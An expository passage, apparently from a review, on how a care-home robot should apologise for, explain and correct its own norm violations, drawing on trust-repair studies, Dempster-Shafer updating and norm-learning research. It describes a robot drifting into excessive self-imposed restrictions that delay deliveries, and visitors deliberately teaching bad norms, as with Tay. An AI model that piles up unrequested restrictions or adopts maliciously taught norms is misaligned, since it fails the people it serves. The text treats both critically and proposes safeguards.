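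Carmo and Jones (2002) proposed separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the robot ought to deliver on time and not apologise, but once it is certain to be late, it actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that the obligations differ only in when they are in force. A designer can use that difference for a promise to deliver by 15:00. The robot has a duty to deliver on time until then, and a duty to apologise begins if it hasn't delivered by then. Timing doesn't help when both norms apply at once, as with the ban on night noise and the duty to keep a necessary alarm short. Those cases need a logic such as the one by Soldà and colleagues described earlier.

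The home should give each of these response norms its own strength and deadline, because the robot can break them too.

### Recognition, reaction and repair

Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, work out a response for robots that have made a commitment. A commitment exists when one party has assured another that it will act in a certain way, the other expects it to do so as a result, and both know this. Their example is a robot like Rackham, which guided visitors round a space museum and should match each visitor's pace. If it goes too fast, it should respond in three stages:

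- **Recognition:** it detects that the visitor has stopped following or is calling "Wait for me!"
- **Reaction:** it apologises, which shows the visitor that it has registered the breach.
- **Repair:** it slows down.

Fernandez Castro and colleagues also distinguish descriptive from normative expectations. People are surprised when someone fails to meet a descriptive expectation, but when the expectation is normative, they may blame the offender or demand a justification. Suppose the robot usually brings the newspaper at about 10:00 but today brings it at 10:20. A resident may be surprised, but the robot owes her an apology only if it had promised a time.

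In this framework, the robot apologises before it corrects its behaviour. This order suits a guide robot, which can apologise and slow down almost at once, but a robot that is still causing harm should stop doing so before it apologises. Fernandez Castro and colleagues add that a robot could assess its own conduct and respond before anyone complains. The framework sets out how to divide up the work, but they had not implemented it, so they could not tell whether it would satisfy visitors.

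### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Most experiments on a robot's response measure trust and compare four things the robot might say. An apology expresses regret, an explanation gives a cause, a promise concerns future conduct, and a denial rejects the blame. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of explanations for a delivery robot. The short one is "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." In a longer one, the robot blames a smudge on its cameras and adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens, which also tells the listener what has changed.

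These responses seem to help. Hindi (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, compared trust repair with no repair. The comparison matters because trust might recover without any repair if the robot goes back to working well. Esterwood and Robert found that repair has an effect, but apologies don't always work.

In *Do You Still Trust Me?*, Esterwood and Robert had earlier tested four strategies for repairing trust, using more and less humanlike robots. Their preliminary results cover 164 people, about 20 in each of eight groups, so chance could easily hide or exaggerate a modest difference. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues cite work by the same pair as evidence that explaining a failure repairs more trust than denying it or only apologising.

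Denial has the weakest support. Reviewing earlier work, Zhang and colleagues report that denial sometimes does worse than no repair, and that apologies in which the robot accepts the blame do better. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. A robot that denied a violation recorded in its own log would also be lying, even if the denial restored trust.

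*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which explanations that blamed external factors restored the most trust and those that admitted a lack of integrity restored the least. A designer shouldn't use this result to choose an excuse, because the robot can blame an external factor, such as a lift, only if that factor was at fault.

Trust can also recover unevenly. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology strongly restored people's opinion of the robot's communication, partly restored their opinion of its competence, and had less effect on their confidence in its decisions. The study recommends adding corrective action and evidence to the apology, such as a photograph of the workspace. A care-home robot that delivered to the wrong room could show the nurse the corrected room number.

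Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes, according to Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!* After three violations, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust, the University of Michigan School of Information reports. Robert describes three violations only as a possible limit, and people may lose patience sooner. In the study of facial and audio expressions, people became less willing to reassign work to the robot after as few as two errors.

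Promises are especially risky: *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study, found that trust was significantly lower when the robot made a promise and then broke it than when it gave a general apology. So when the robot says what will change, it should describe something it has already done or can reliably do. If it apologises for the same squeaking wheel every night, people can tell that nobody has fixed it.

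These studies treat higher trust as success, but a care home should want trust to match the robot's reliability. If the robot is likely to be late again tomorrow, an apology that persuades a nurse to rely on the robot could do harm.

### Errors and choices

A robot may fail in competence, meaning it tried to follow the norm and couldn't, or in integrity, meaning it appears to have put something else ahead of the norm or to have been dishonest. *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that integrity violations did more damage to moral trust, while competence violations affected trust in the robot's performance.

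Tian and Oviatt note in *Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction* that a technical failure can cause a robot to break a norm, so a violation isn't necessarily a failure of integrity. A robot that interrupts because its speech program is slow has been rude, but only through incompetence.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the reason for a violation affects trust. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, played two military missions in a computer game. A virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned of explosives. During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. In one, the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated three aspects of the partner's trustworthiness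 from 1 to 5: ability, benevolence (concern for the student's interests) and integrity.

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
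| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error explanation improved all three ratings, although the ability rating stayed a full point below its starting level. The choice explanation improved only the ability rating, and the average benevolence rating fell further. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and robot partners, but with 22 students in each group they could have missed a small one. They also had no condition without an explanation, so some of the recovery may have been due to the passing of time, though time alone can't account for the difference between the two explanations.

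Regaining trust can conflict with honesty when a robot breaks a norm for a good reason. Suppose it sees two residents talking and drives between them to bring another resident insulin. Blaming its camera would probably regain more trust, but it would be a lie. Giving the full reason would reveal that someone has diabetes. The robot could say "Sorry, I have an urgent delivery", which is true and discreet. People may accept this more readily than the game partner's explanation because the robot's choice protects someone, but Kox and colleagues didn't test that kind of choice.

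### Robots that swear after a mistake

Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025), in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, tested whether a robot should say anything after a mistake, and whether swearing would help. In two online studies, 76 students and 98 American adults watched videos of Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, bumping into a table, knocking over a cup and dropping a pen. The robot then said nothing, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore.

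In both studies, people rated the robot warmer and more competent when it spoke, but swearing caused more discomfort than the other responses. When the researchers left out the video with a religious curse, the difference in discomfort disappeared among the students but remained in the broader group.

In the third study, the robot bumped into a table while bringing gift bags to 52 people on a university campus.

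| | Silent | "Oops" | Swore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average funniness, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| People who called it relatable | 16.7% | 64.7% | 88.2% |
| People who laughed | 16.7% | 70.5% | 76.4% |
| People who felt uncomfortable | 33.3% | 41.2% | 35.3% |

None of the differences between "Oops" and swearing was statistically significant. Ratings of the robot's friendliness, its service and the overall experience didn't differ significantly among the three groups either. Speaking made the robot funnier and more relatable, but there is no clear evidence that it improved the service. In a care home, swearing would risk offending someone and would have no clear advantage over "Oops".

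About 22% of the people in the silent group hadn't noticed the mistake, so a robot that apologises for everything will draw attention to trivial errors that nobody would have seen. If it responds to every alarm from the reaction detector described earlier, it will also often apologise when it has done nothing wrong, because most of those alarms are false. A robot can keep quiet about a harmless slip, but hiding a serious violation because nobody noticed it is itself a violation.

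### Keeping the response in proportion

Most research on proportionate responses concerns robots that rebuke people or refuse their requests. Hanson and colleagues report that Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) found that people liked a robot less when the politeness of its refusal didn't match the severity of the violation.

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, turn this idea into a formula for choosing a rebuke. Let S be the violation's actual severity, Sᵢ the severity that observer i perceives, and C the severity that the rebuke conveys. The moral benefit is

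Σ (|S − Sᵢ| − |S − C|)

where the sum runs over all the observers, including the offender. Suppose a visitor mocks a resident, and the only observers are the visitor and a nurse. The actual severity is 5 out of 10, but both observers think it is 2. A rebuke that conveys 5 has a benefit of 3 for each of them, or 6 in total. One that conveys 9 gives 3 − 4 = −1 for each, or −2 in total, because it misleads them more than saying nothing would.

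The model then subtracts a social penalty. For each observer, it multiplies how much the offender cares about that person's opinion by how much the rebuke threatens the offender's public image, or "face".

Wen and Williams call their model naive and list its difficulties. A victim may not want the robot to speak for her, and an onlooker who has done the same thing may feel accused. Adding ten onlookers matters more when there are two than when there are already 102. Some loss of face may also help an offender learn, but a robot that gave this benefit too much weight might look for chances to shame people in public.

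Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, tested the wording of rebukes with 200 people online. In their videos, a man asks a robot to do something improper while his colleague is out of the room. His requests range from tampering with her pay to playing a prank on her. The robot answers in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

| Style | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
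|---|---|---|
| Formal, with apologies or appeals to rules | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Informal and chummy | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Hinting | 5.14 | 4.05 |

The two direct styles did better on both measures, and Mott and colleagues found no clear sign that the best style depended on how bad the request was.

Some of this probably also applies when a robot responds to its own violation. The apology should convey how bad the violation was, and "I drove between you" is clearer than "Somebody's in a hurry today!" Hanson and colleagues conclude that a robot refusing a command should consistently mention the norm. An apology could also mention the norm, as in "I shouldn't have driven between you", instead of mentioning only a faulty camera.

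The formula itself does not suit robots well. A robot cannot lose face, so the model would assign no penalty to grovelling, although it could embarrass the listener or waste her time. The model also gives an apology no benefit if the listener already knows exactly how bad the violation was, but she may still want one because it shows that the robot has registered what it did.

Experiments have not yet shown whether people prefer direct language when the robot is the offender. It is also unclear how the tone of an apology should change with the severity of the violation. Kim, Cha and Jo plan an online experiment on part of this question (*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, 2026). It will compare humorous and ordinary apologies after minor and serious errors. They expect humour to help after minor errors, but to lose its advantage or backfire after serious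 ones.

### Three cases in the care home

The six steps lead to very different responses to different violations:

| Step | Cuts between two speakers | Brings medicine late | Tells a visitor a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Leaves by the shorter route | Drops less urgent tasks | Breaks off mid-sentence |
| Undo | Nothing to undo | Delivers, cancels or asks a nurse, as the home has specified | Can't undo it, but doesn't repeat or confirm it |
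| Acknowledge | "Sorry." | "I'm 20 minutes late. I'm sorry." | "I shouldn't have discussed that." |
| Explain | Only if someone asks | "The lift was out of order." | To a nurse, in private |
| Say what will change | Nothing aloud | Gives a realistic new time if it is still on its way | Leaves this to the home |
| Report | Logs it | Tells a nurse if the delay could matter medically | Tells a nurse at once |

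In the first case, one quiet "Sorry" on the way out is enough, because a long apology would disturb the residents more than the violation did. Suppose the robot takes two seconds to cross between them and then says, "I am sorry that I drove between you. My camera did not detect that you were talking. I will take another route next time and I hope you enjoy your afternoon." At 150 words a minute, the apology takes about 12 seconds, six times as long as the crossing.

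When medicine is going to be late, the robot can often respond before the deadline. If the lift fails at 14:50, it can tell the nurse immediately that it won't arrive by 15:00, which gives her time to fetch the medicine herself. Any new promise should allow for delays. If the time left in the trip is normally distributed with a mean of six minutes and a standard deviation of two, the robot would break a promise of six minutes half the time but keep a promise of ten minutes about 98% of the time. If it is late for the third time in a week, another apology will do little good, and someone should change the schedule or the route.

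The disclosed diagnosis is the hardest case because the visitor can't unlearn it. If the robot claims that it was mistaken and the resident is healthy, it adds a lie to the disclosure. If it apologises at length, it may confirm the diagnosis or reveal it to someone nearby. The robot should say as little as possible to the visitor and then tell a nurse what it said, to whom and when. It must also keep the log, because the home can't limit the damage without knowing what happened. The robot has wronged the resident, who may not know about the disclosure, so a member of staff should tell her in private.

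### Can a robot's apology be sincere?

People who apologise normally express regret, which a robot may not have. Kox and colleagues write that artificial agents lack intentions of their own, so their choices reflect their developers' preferences, and that machines have nothing to lose. On this view, a robot's "I'm sorry" is an imitation that may win forgiveness under false pretences and may draw attention away from the people responsible for the fault. Shippy and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to forgive a robot that showed emotion, which a robot could do without feeling any.

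One reply is that an apology has a function that doesn't depend on feelings. In the account by Fernandez Castro and colleagues, it shows the other person that the robot has registered its breach, and it prepares for the repair. When a recorded announcement apologises for a late train, passengers learn that the railway accepts that the train is late, even though they don't suppose that the loudspeaker feels regret. This reply justifies "I was late, and I shouldn't have been", but not "I feel terrible about this", which claims a feeling that the robot may not have.

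The robot can also apologise on behalf of people who do regret the violation. "The home is sorry that your medicine was late" can be sincere if the staff care about the delay and try to prevent the next one. Staff can approve that sentence in advance for routine delays. After a disclosure, the resident should hear the apology from a manager, who can answer her questions and take responsibility for what happened.

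## Changing behaviour after a violation

A robot that has apologised for a violation will repeat it unless its program, hardware or table of norms changes. The change may be as small as taking a different route or as large as adding a new norm.

### Four kinds of correction

| What changes | When it is the right correction | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The robot had the right norm and failed to keep it | Its wheel squeaks at night, so someone oils the wheel |
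| The norm's strength | The norm gave way to another too easily | It cuts between speakers to save a few seconds, so the home regrades this from "objectionable" to "unacceptable" |
| The norm's context | The norm exists but wasn't in force there | Residents nap in the lounge after lunch, so the norm of quiet now applies there from 13:00 to 15:00 |
| The set of norms | No norm covers the act | It enters bedrooms unannounced, so the home adds "knock before entering" |

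A designer can find the right row by asking whether the robot would have avoided the violation if it had followed every norm in its table. If so, the norms can stay as they are. If not, the designer can use the log to choose among the other three corrections, depending on whether the relevant norm was active but overridden by another, was inactive, or did not exist.

The home should choose the smallest correction that would have prevented the violation. For the squeaking wheel, that means oiling it, which doesn't affect the robot's other behaviour. If the home instead made night quiet a stronger norm, the wheel would still squeak, and the robot would make long detours around the bedrooms and deliver medicine late, because a norm's strength affects every decision in which it competes with another norm.

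### How far one correction should reach

A resident is eating lunch in her room when the robot brings her post, and she says "Not now!" Her words fit four different conclusions the robot could draw: it shouldn't disturb her while she eats, it should avoid her room at noon, it should stay out of all bedrooms at mealtimes, or nobody wants post brought to their room.

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that people settle such questions by grasping a norm's "spirit", meaning its unstated purposes and limits. They give examples of following only a norm's wording. A moderator asks a man who keeps interrupting to stop talking, and he then refuses to speak even when invited. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot was right to wait at a traffic light, but it stopped on the ramp between pavement and road and blocked a wheelchair user who needed the ramp to finish crossing.

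Physical surroundings are a poor guide to when a norm applies. People ask for directions in car parks, in hotel lobbies and over the phone, and these situations share only that one person wants to know the way and another may know it. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot could start with a detailed description of the first case and drop details as it meets different cases that call for the same behaviour.

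In the care home, the first description might be "this resident, room 12, Tuesday, 12:20, eating, post". If she objects again while eating on Friday evening, the robot removes the day and the hour. If the man in room 15 also objects to post during lunch, it removes the person and the room. The robot then has a rule against non-urgent deliveries to anyone who is eating in their room.

If the robot starts with the narrowest description of a violation and widens it step by step, it needs a new case for each step, and that case may be another violation. This is tolerable for rules about post but not for rules about confidentiality. Suppose a nurse stops the robot from telling a man his sister's diagnosis. From the narrowest description, the robot would learn only to withhold that woman's diagnosis from that brother. For a serious prohibition, the robot should start with the widest plausible rule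 and make exceptions only when someone responsible approves them.

A robot can learn which rule it broke faster from a person's reason for objecting than from more cases. "I'm eating" suggests a rule about meals, while "I don't want that machine in here" suggests a rule about the person's room. Arnold and Scheutz point out that praise or blame alone doesn't necessarily convey the reason for it, so the robot can ask, "Should I wait until you've finished eating?"

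Some corrections apply in several rooms but not to everyone in them. When an ambulance crew enters a library, the rule of silence no longer applies, and people make way for the crew, including in the office and the bookshop on its way out. An electrician making a critical repair in the same building should keep working, because that work also keeps people safe.

Arnold and Scheutz doubted that a program could learn the spirit of "wait for your turn" from people's ratings of examples, and asked whether it would take 100, 1,000 or more. Language models have improved since then. In the household tests by Kim and colleagues described earlier, models followed the rules they were given even after the researchers had reversed them. This shows that the models can apply a stated rule, which is easier than judging how broadly an unexplained "Not now!" applies.

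### Keeping belief and ignorance apart

Before a robot changes a norm, it has to weigh reports that may conflict. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that twenty people disagree evenly or that the robot has asked nobody. Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, distinguishes these cases with two numbers. The *belief* in a statement is the weight of the evidence that supports it, and its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. The gap between the two measures ignorance. A robot that has heard nothing has the interval [0, 1] from belief to plausibility, while one with strong but evenly divided evidence has [0.5, 0.5].

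Suppose the robot doesn't know whether it may enter the dining room during meals. A nurse says it is forbidden, and the robot gives her report a weight of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 goes to "unknown", not to "allowed". A cook also says it is forbidden, and his or her report gets a weight of 0.5. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights, so the chance that neither report settles the matter is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The belief in "forbidden" is therefore 0.8, and the interval is [0.8, 1].

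A resident then says that the robot may come in, with a weight of 0.5:

| | Resident: allowed (0.5) | Resident: unknown (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports: forbidden (0.8) | 0.40, contradiction | 0.40, forbidden |
| Earlier reports: unknown (0.2) | 0.10, allowed | 0.10, unknown |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other three products by their sum, 0.6. "Forbidden" gets 0.67, and "allowed" and "unknown" get 0.17 each. The belief that entering is forbidden falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and its interval becomes [0.67, 0.83].

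The robot still needs a threshold for acting on the result. The program in Olson and Forbus (2023), *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, adopts a norm by default when the midpoint of the interval is at least 0.9. In the dining-room case, the midpoint is exactly 0.9 after two reports and 0.75 after the third, so the resident's answer would stop the robot from adopting the norm.

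The robot should log the discarded contradiction of 0.40, because it may mean that the nurse was thinking of lunch and the resident of afternoon tea. In that case, the robot needs two contexts rather than an average. Dempster's rule also assumes that the reports are independent. If the nurse repeats herself and the robot counts her report twice, its belief rises from 0.6 to 0.84 with no new evidence.

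Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, use a different update:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new report

The two weights add up to 1, and plausibility follows the same formula. The larger p₁ is relative to p₂, the more slowly the robot revises its beliefs. The framework can also give reliable sources more weight.

Sarathy and colleagues tested this with people's answers about what is permitted in a library and a boardroom. Two simulated agents moved from one room to the other, but only Agent 1 always knew where it was. In the data, 42% of people said that talking was permitted in the library. Agent 1's final interval of [0.27, 0.64] contained that figure. Agent 2's interval of [0.57, 0.78] was too high because it had counted some boardroom evidence towards the library. Agent 2's interval was also narrower, so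 a robot that confuses two places can become more certain of a wrong estimate.

### Thirty questions for Pepper

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tested this kind of norm on a real robot, Pepper. They drove it through ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper looked around, guessed the kind of place and checked its guess with the experimenter. It was right in four of the five places that were of a new kind and four of the five that were of a kind it had already seen. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there, such as talk quietly or walk around. The three questions took about ten seconds.

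After one answer, Pepper stored [1, 1] for "permitted" or [0, 0] for "not permitted". The experimenter said that quiet talking was not permitted in the first library, but that it was permitted in the second. Pepper then changed its interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Dempster's rule can't produce that result, because it divides by zero when two fully certain answers contradict each other. The formula from Sarathy and colleagues, with equal weights, would give [0.5, 0.5].

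Pepper's interval therefore stays closer to whichever answer came first. Other entries changed from [1, 1] to [0.5, 1], so a "yes" followed by a "no" leaves the interval closer to "permitted", and the reverse order leaves it closer to "not permitted". In a care home, the order of two equally good reports shouldn't decide a norm.

The published table also implies that Pepper recorded 18 norms as certain on the basis of one answer each. It could ask at most 30 questions, three in each of ten places. It stored 24 norms, and six of them had received contradictory answers, so those six took at least 12 questions. That leaves at most 18 questions for the other 18 norms. Every question that Pepper asked twice in the same kind of place got two different answers. "Library" may be too broad a context if one library has a silent reading room and the other doesn't.

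Ayub and Wagner's experiment shows that a robot can collect norms quickly by asking, though they assumed that the experimenter answered correctly. They did not use the norms to choose the robot's actions, leaving that for later work, so they did not test whether Pepper would behave better afterwards.

### Learning from rewards

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. A designer could give the care-home robot −1 for every frown. But a robot that lost points in the lounge might learn to avoid the lounge, or to leave whenever someone looks at it. Nobody could then find what it had learned in its program and delete it. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that an agent that stores explicit norms can cite them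 to justify what it did, even when two of them conflict.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) combines the two approaches by calculating rewards from written norms. Robby, a simulated robot, has to buy a battery in a shop. Its norms are to pick up the right goods, pay at the till and do these in that order. A program checks Robby's movements and marks each norm as fulfilled, violated or neither. In the simplest version, Robby gets its main reward only when it has fulfilled all the norms.

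That was enough in a shop with three items. With 13 items, Robby failed in almost all of ten training runs when it received the full 162-number description of the shop. It succeeded in almost all runs when it received a 39-number description that covered only the terms used in the norms, such as "buyer" and "goods". After this training, Robby could also buy a drill instead of a battery without retraining. The same program also controlled a forklift robot in a factory yard, where "goods" meant a box and "pay" meant leaving the box at a hatch. The forklift succeeded in most attempts, while a program trained from scratch in the yard achieved nothing significant in four million steps.

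Tomic and colleagues then added a norm to leave by the door after paying, and gave a partial reward for each norm. Partial rewards can mislead a robot, because it may break one norm and still collect the rewards for the others. After a violation, they therefore either stopped all further rewards or restarted the attempt at once. Restarting worked slightly better.

This method suits the first kind of correction, a better action under the same norm. Moving from the battery to the drill also resembles a change of context. But the method can't detect a missing norm. If nobody has written "knock before entering", the simulated robot will learn to enter bedrooms quickly and will never lose reward for failing to knock.

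Robby could also violate its norms thousands of times without harming anyone. Malle and colleagues would allow trial and error in virtual worlds but not among people. They add that building a virtual world that is realistic enough may be as hard as giving the robot its norms from the start.

### How fast to change

How quickly a robot changes a norm should depend on how much harm a wrong change would do. If it wrongly stops greeting people, a few feel ignored until it starts again, but if it wrongly concludes that it may discuss diagnoses, it can't undo the first disclosure. So the robot should tighten a serious norm quickly and loosen it slowly, but it can tighten and loosen a mild one at the same speed.

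The formula from Sarathy and colleagues can express this if p₂, the weight of a new report, depends on the direction of the change. In this invented example, the robot treats an act as forbidden when its belief is above 0.5, and each new report is fully certain.

| | Weight of a report that tightens | Reports needed to go from 0.1 to above 0.5 | Weight of a report that loosens | Reports needed to go from 0.9 to below 0.5 |
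|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild norm | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Serious norm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 12 |

Even twelve reports shouldn't be enough to loosen the strongest norms. Twelve visitors could each tell the robot that discussing diagnoses is fine, and all of them would be wrong. A manager should have to approve any loosening of the confidentiality norm, and so should the resident if the information is hers. The robot also shouldn't learn about such a norm by breaking it, as the models in NormGym mostly did.

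The time horizon also limits how fast a robot may loosen a norm, because some harm takes weeks to show. Suppose the home relaxes its rules on what the robot may say to relatives. Assume that every justified complaint arrives eventually, and that half of the outstanding ones arrive every three weeks. After one week, 79% of the complaints would still be outstanding, so a week without complaints is weak evidence that the change is harmless. After 12 weeks, only about 6% would be outstanding. By contrast, people react to a greeting within seconds, so the home can judge a change to that norm in a day or two.

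A robot that tightens its rules quickly and loosens them slowly becomes more and more restricted. Suppose it uses ten corridors, and each open corridor has a 3% chance per week of being banned because of a false alarm. If nobody lifts these bans, about two corridors remain open after a year. If staff review the bans and lift a quarter of them each week, about nine stay open on average.

Excessive caution is hard to notice because the robot avoids the situations that would show it is unnecessary. If a robot never enters the lounge, nobody there frowns at it, but nobody tells it that it would be welcome either. Its caution can also lead it to violate other norms, for example by bringing medicine late because it avoids the shortest route. The home should therefore count the restrictions the robot has added and the deliveries they delay, as well as its violations. Each restriction based on a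 mild norm can be set to expire on a given date unless someone renews it.

### Testing, logging and reversing a change

A revised norm can cause new violations, so the home should test it before the robot uses it. An easy first test is to replay old delivery records. Suppose the new norm is "do not enter a bedroom while the resident is eating", and the robot made 600 bedroom deliveries last month. The replay shows that the norm would have delayed 90 of them, including 12 medicine deliveries that would have missed their promised time. The home can then exempt medicine before the robot starts using the norm.

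Replaying records can't show how people would have reacted to the new behaviour. The next test should use staged cases:

- The original incident, which the revised norm should now prevent.
- Similar cases in which the norm should not apply, such as a resident with an empty plate.
- An emergency, such as a resident who is choking on her lunch.
- A conflict with each stronger norm.

If the robot passes, the home can try the change on one corridor for a period that suits the norm's time horizon. Staff can approve changes to mild norms in batches, but someone responsible should approve each change to a serious norm individually.

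For every change, the log should contain the old and new wording, the kind of correction, the incident that prompted it, the reports and their weights, the person who approved it and a review date. With this record, the home can restore the old version or withdraw one bad report and recalculate. In the dining-room example, suppose the nurse says she was thinking of a different room. Without her report, the cook's 0.5 and the resident's 0.5 give an interval of [0.33, 0.67], so the robot no longer has reason to favour either answer. If the log had contained only the final interval of [0.67, 0.83], nobody could have removed her contribution.

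Reversing one change may affect later changes that depend on it. If the home added "knock before entering" in March and "wait ten seconds after knocking" in April, removing the March norm leaves the robot with a norm about waiting after a knock but none requiring it to knock. The log should therefore also record which changes depend on which.

### Malicious teachers

Someone may teach the robot a bad norm on purpose. Malle and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write abusive messages. Dempster's rule does not prevent this if the robot treats repeated statements as independent. If the robot had no contrary evidence and gave each statement a weight of 0.6, a visitor who said ten times that diagnoses are public would raise its belief to 0.9999. The robot should count each person only once per question and give strangers little or no weight on serious norms.

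Even a robot that counts its teachers' judgements accurately will learn the wrong norms if most of those teachers are hostile or mistaken. Olson argues that an agent needs other people's feedback to keep up with conventions, but should grasp basic moral norms without it. Olson and Forbus turned this idea into a program with five fixed principles. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. If a principle covers an act, it overrides what the program has been taught about that act. For example, the program contains the facts that kicking is a way of harming and that a dog can be harmed, so it will classify kicking a dog as wrong however often someone calls it good.

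To test the program, Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of wrongdoing from psychology studies, 40 moral and 93 conventional, and reversed every label. In this "Inverted World", people are obliged to hit one another and to eat with their fingers. They report that the program with principles could still judge moral cases correctly and also learned the inverted conventions. It was right to learn them, because a newcomer to a society that eats with its fingers should do the same.

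The test somewhat favoured the program. Where the psychology studies disagreed about whether a case was moral, Olson and Forbus chose the label that matched their principles. They also added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. The protection depends on that knowledge too. If it doesn't connect revealing a diagnosis with harm, the principle against harm won't stop a visitor from teaching the robot to gossip. A care home should therefore write confidentiality directly into the fixed set.

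### Seven troubles with following norms

A robot can also learn bad norms from people who mean well. The philosophers Coggins and Steinert, whose critique Arnold and Scheutz discuss, question whether robots should follow a community's norms at all and describe seven problems with doing so. The care-home examples and safeguards below are illustrations.

| Trouble | In the care home | Safeguard | What it leaves unsolved |
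|---|---|---|---|
| Bias towards one group's norms | The robot uses first names, which some residents find rude | Ask every group, and store personal exceptions | Nobody asks a group that nobody has thought of |
| Paternalism | It refuses to bring a second dessert "for your health" | Let residents overrule norms that protect only themselves | Some residents can't judge the risk |
| Tyranny of the majority | 21 residents want music in the lounge, and 19 don't | Put basic rights beyond any vote, and alternate where possible | A shared room has only one volume at a time |
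| Pluralistic ignorance | Residents dress formally for dinner because each thinks the others insist | Ask in private | Some people will still hide their view |
| Paths of least resistance | Staff believe in equality but answer male colleagues first, and the robot copies them | Compare learned norms with the home's stated values | Staff may resent a robot that departs from their habits |
| Outdated norms | The robot still offers to shake hands after an outbreak has ended the custom | Set review dates | The first people to drop a norm look like violators |
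| Norm change caused by robots | Residents get used to barking orders at the robot, and then bark at nurses | Survey habits before and after the robot arrives | Removing the robot may not restore the old habits |

Pluralistic ignorance means that people follow a norm they privately dislike because they wrongly believe that others support it. Observing more behaviour reinforces the false belief, since everyone follows the norm. The home can detect the problem by asking residents in private whether they want the norm and how many of the others they think want it. If nine of 30 residents want formal dress but the average guess is 22, the norm depends on a mistaken belief about its support. A robot that reminds people to dress for dinner would strengthen that belief, because residents would take the reminders as further evidence of support.

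Some safeguards work against each other. Frequent updates help with outdated norms, but they also give a malicious teacher or a temporary majority more chances to change the robot. Fixed principles protect minorities, but whoever writes them may be biased or paternalistic. The home can reduce this conflict by updating mild norms often and reviewing the fixed principles rarely, with residents and outsiders taking part.

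Arnold and Scheutz reply that communities often rely on norms to change their norms, for example when members agree on how to raise an objection. They also argue that a robot without explicit norms is just as open to error and ill intent, and that its designers can more easily avoid the question of values. That is a good reason to write norms down where people can dispute them, though it doesn't settle who should win the dispute.

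### When people object and the robot should not change

Some objections are evidence that the robot did the right thing. For example, suppose a man asks about his neighbour's illness and the robot declines to answer. He frowns, raises his voice and complains to the manager, all of which the reaction detector treats as signs of a norm violation. If the robot learned from his anger, it would become less discreet with the visitors who push hardest.

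Such people often give reasons. Arnold and Scheutz cite the sociologists Sykes and Matza, who described five ways people excuse breaking a norm, such as claiming that nobody gets hurt or that a higher loyalty justifies it. Someone who says "I'm practically family, and I only want to help" is using both excuses. The robot can't reliably tell whether the speaker is sincere, so it needs a fixed limit on which norms a conversation can change. It can say, "I can't discuss residents, but a nurse can help you," without changing the norm.

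A useful test is whether the person the norm protects has agreed to the change. Confidentiality protects the resident, so the robot should go by her consent rather than the neighbour's annoyance. The number of people who object is irrelevant. If four residents tell the robot not to serve a fifth because of her religion, it should go on serving her and tell a member of staff.

The robot should still log these objections, because the home may have made a mistake. For example, the neighbour may be the resident's legal representative, whom nobody had entered in the system. A manager can correct that record without relaxing the norm for anyone else.

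An objection can also justify choosing a better action even when the norm should stay the same. If the robot sounds its alarm because a resident is on the floor and twelve people complain about the noise, it shouldn't learn to stay silent next time. But the home should check whether the robot first tried sending the night nurse a silent message.
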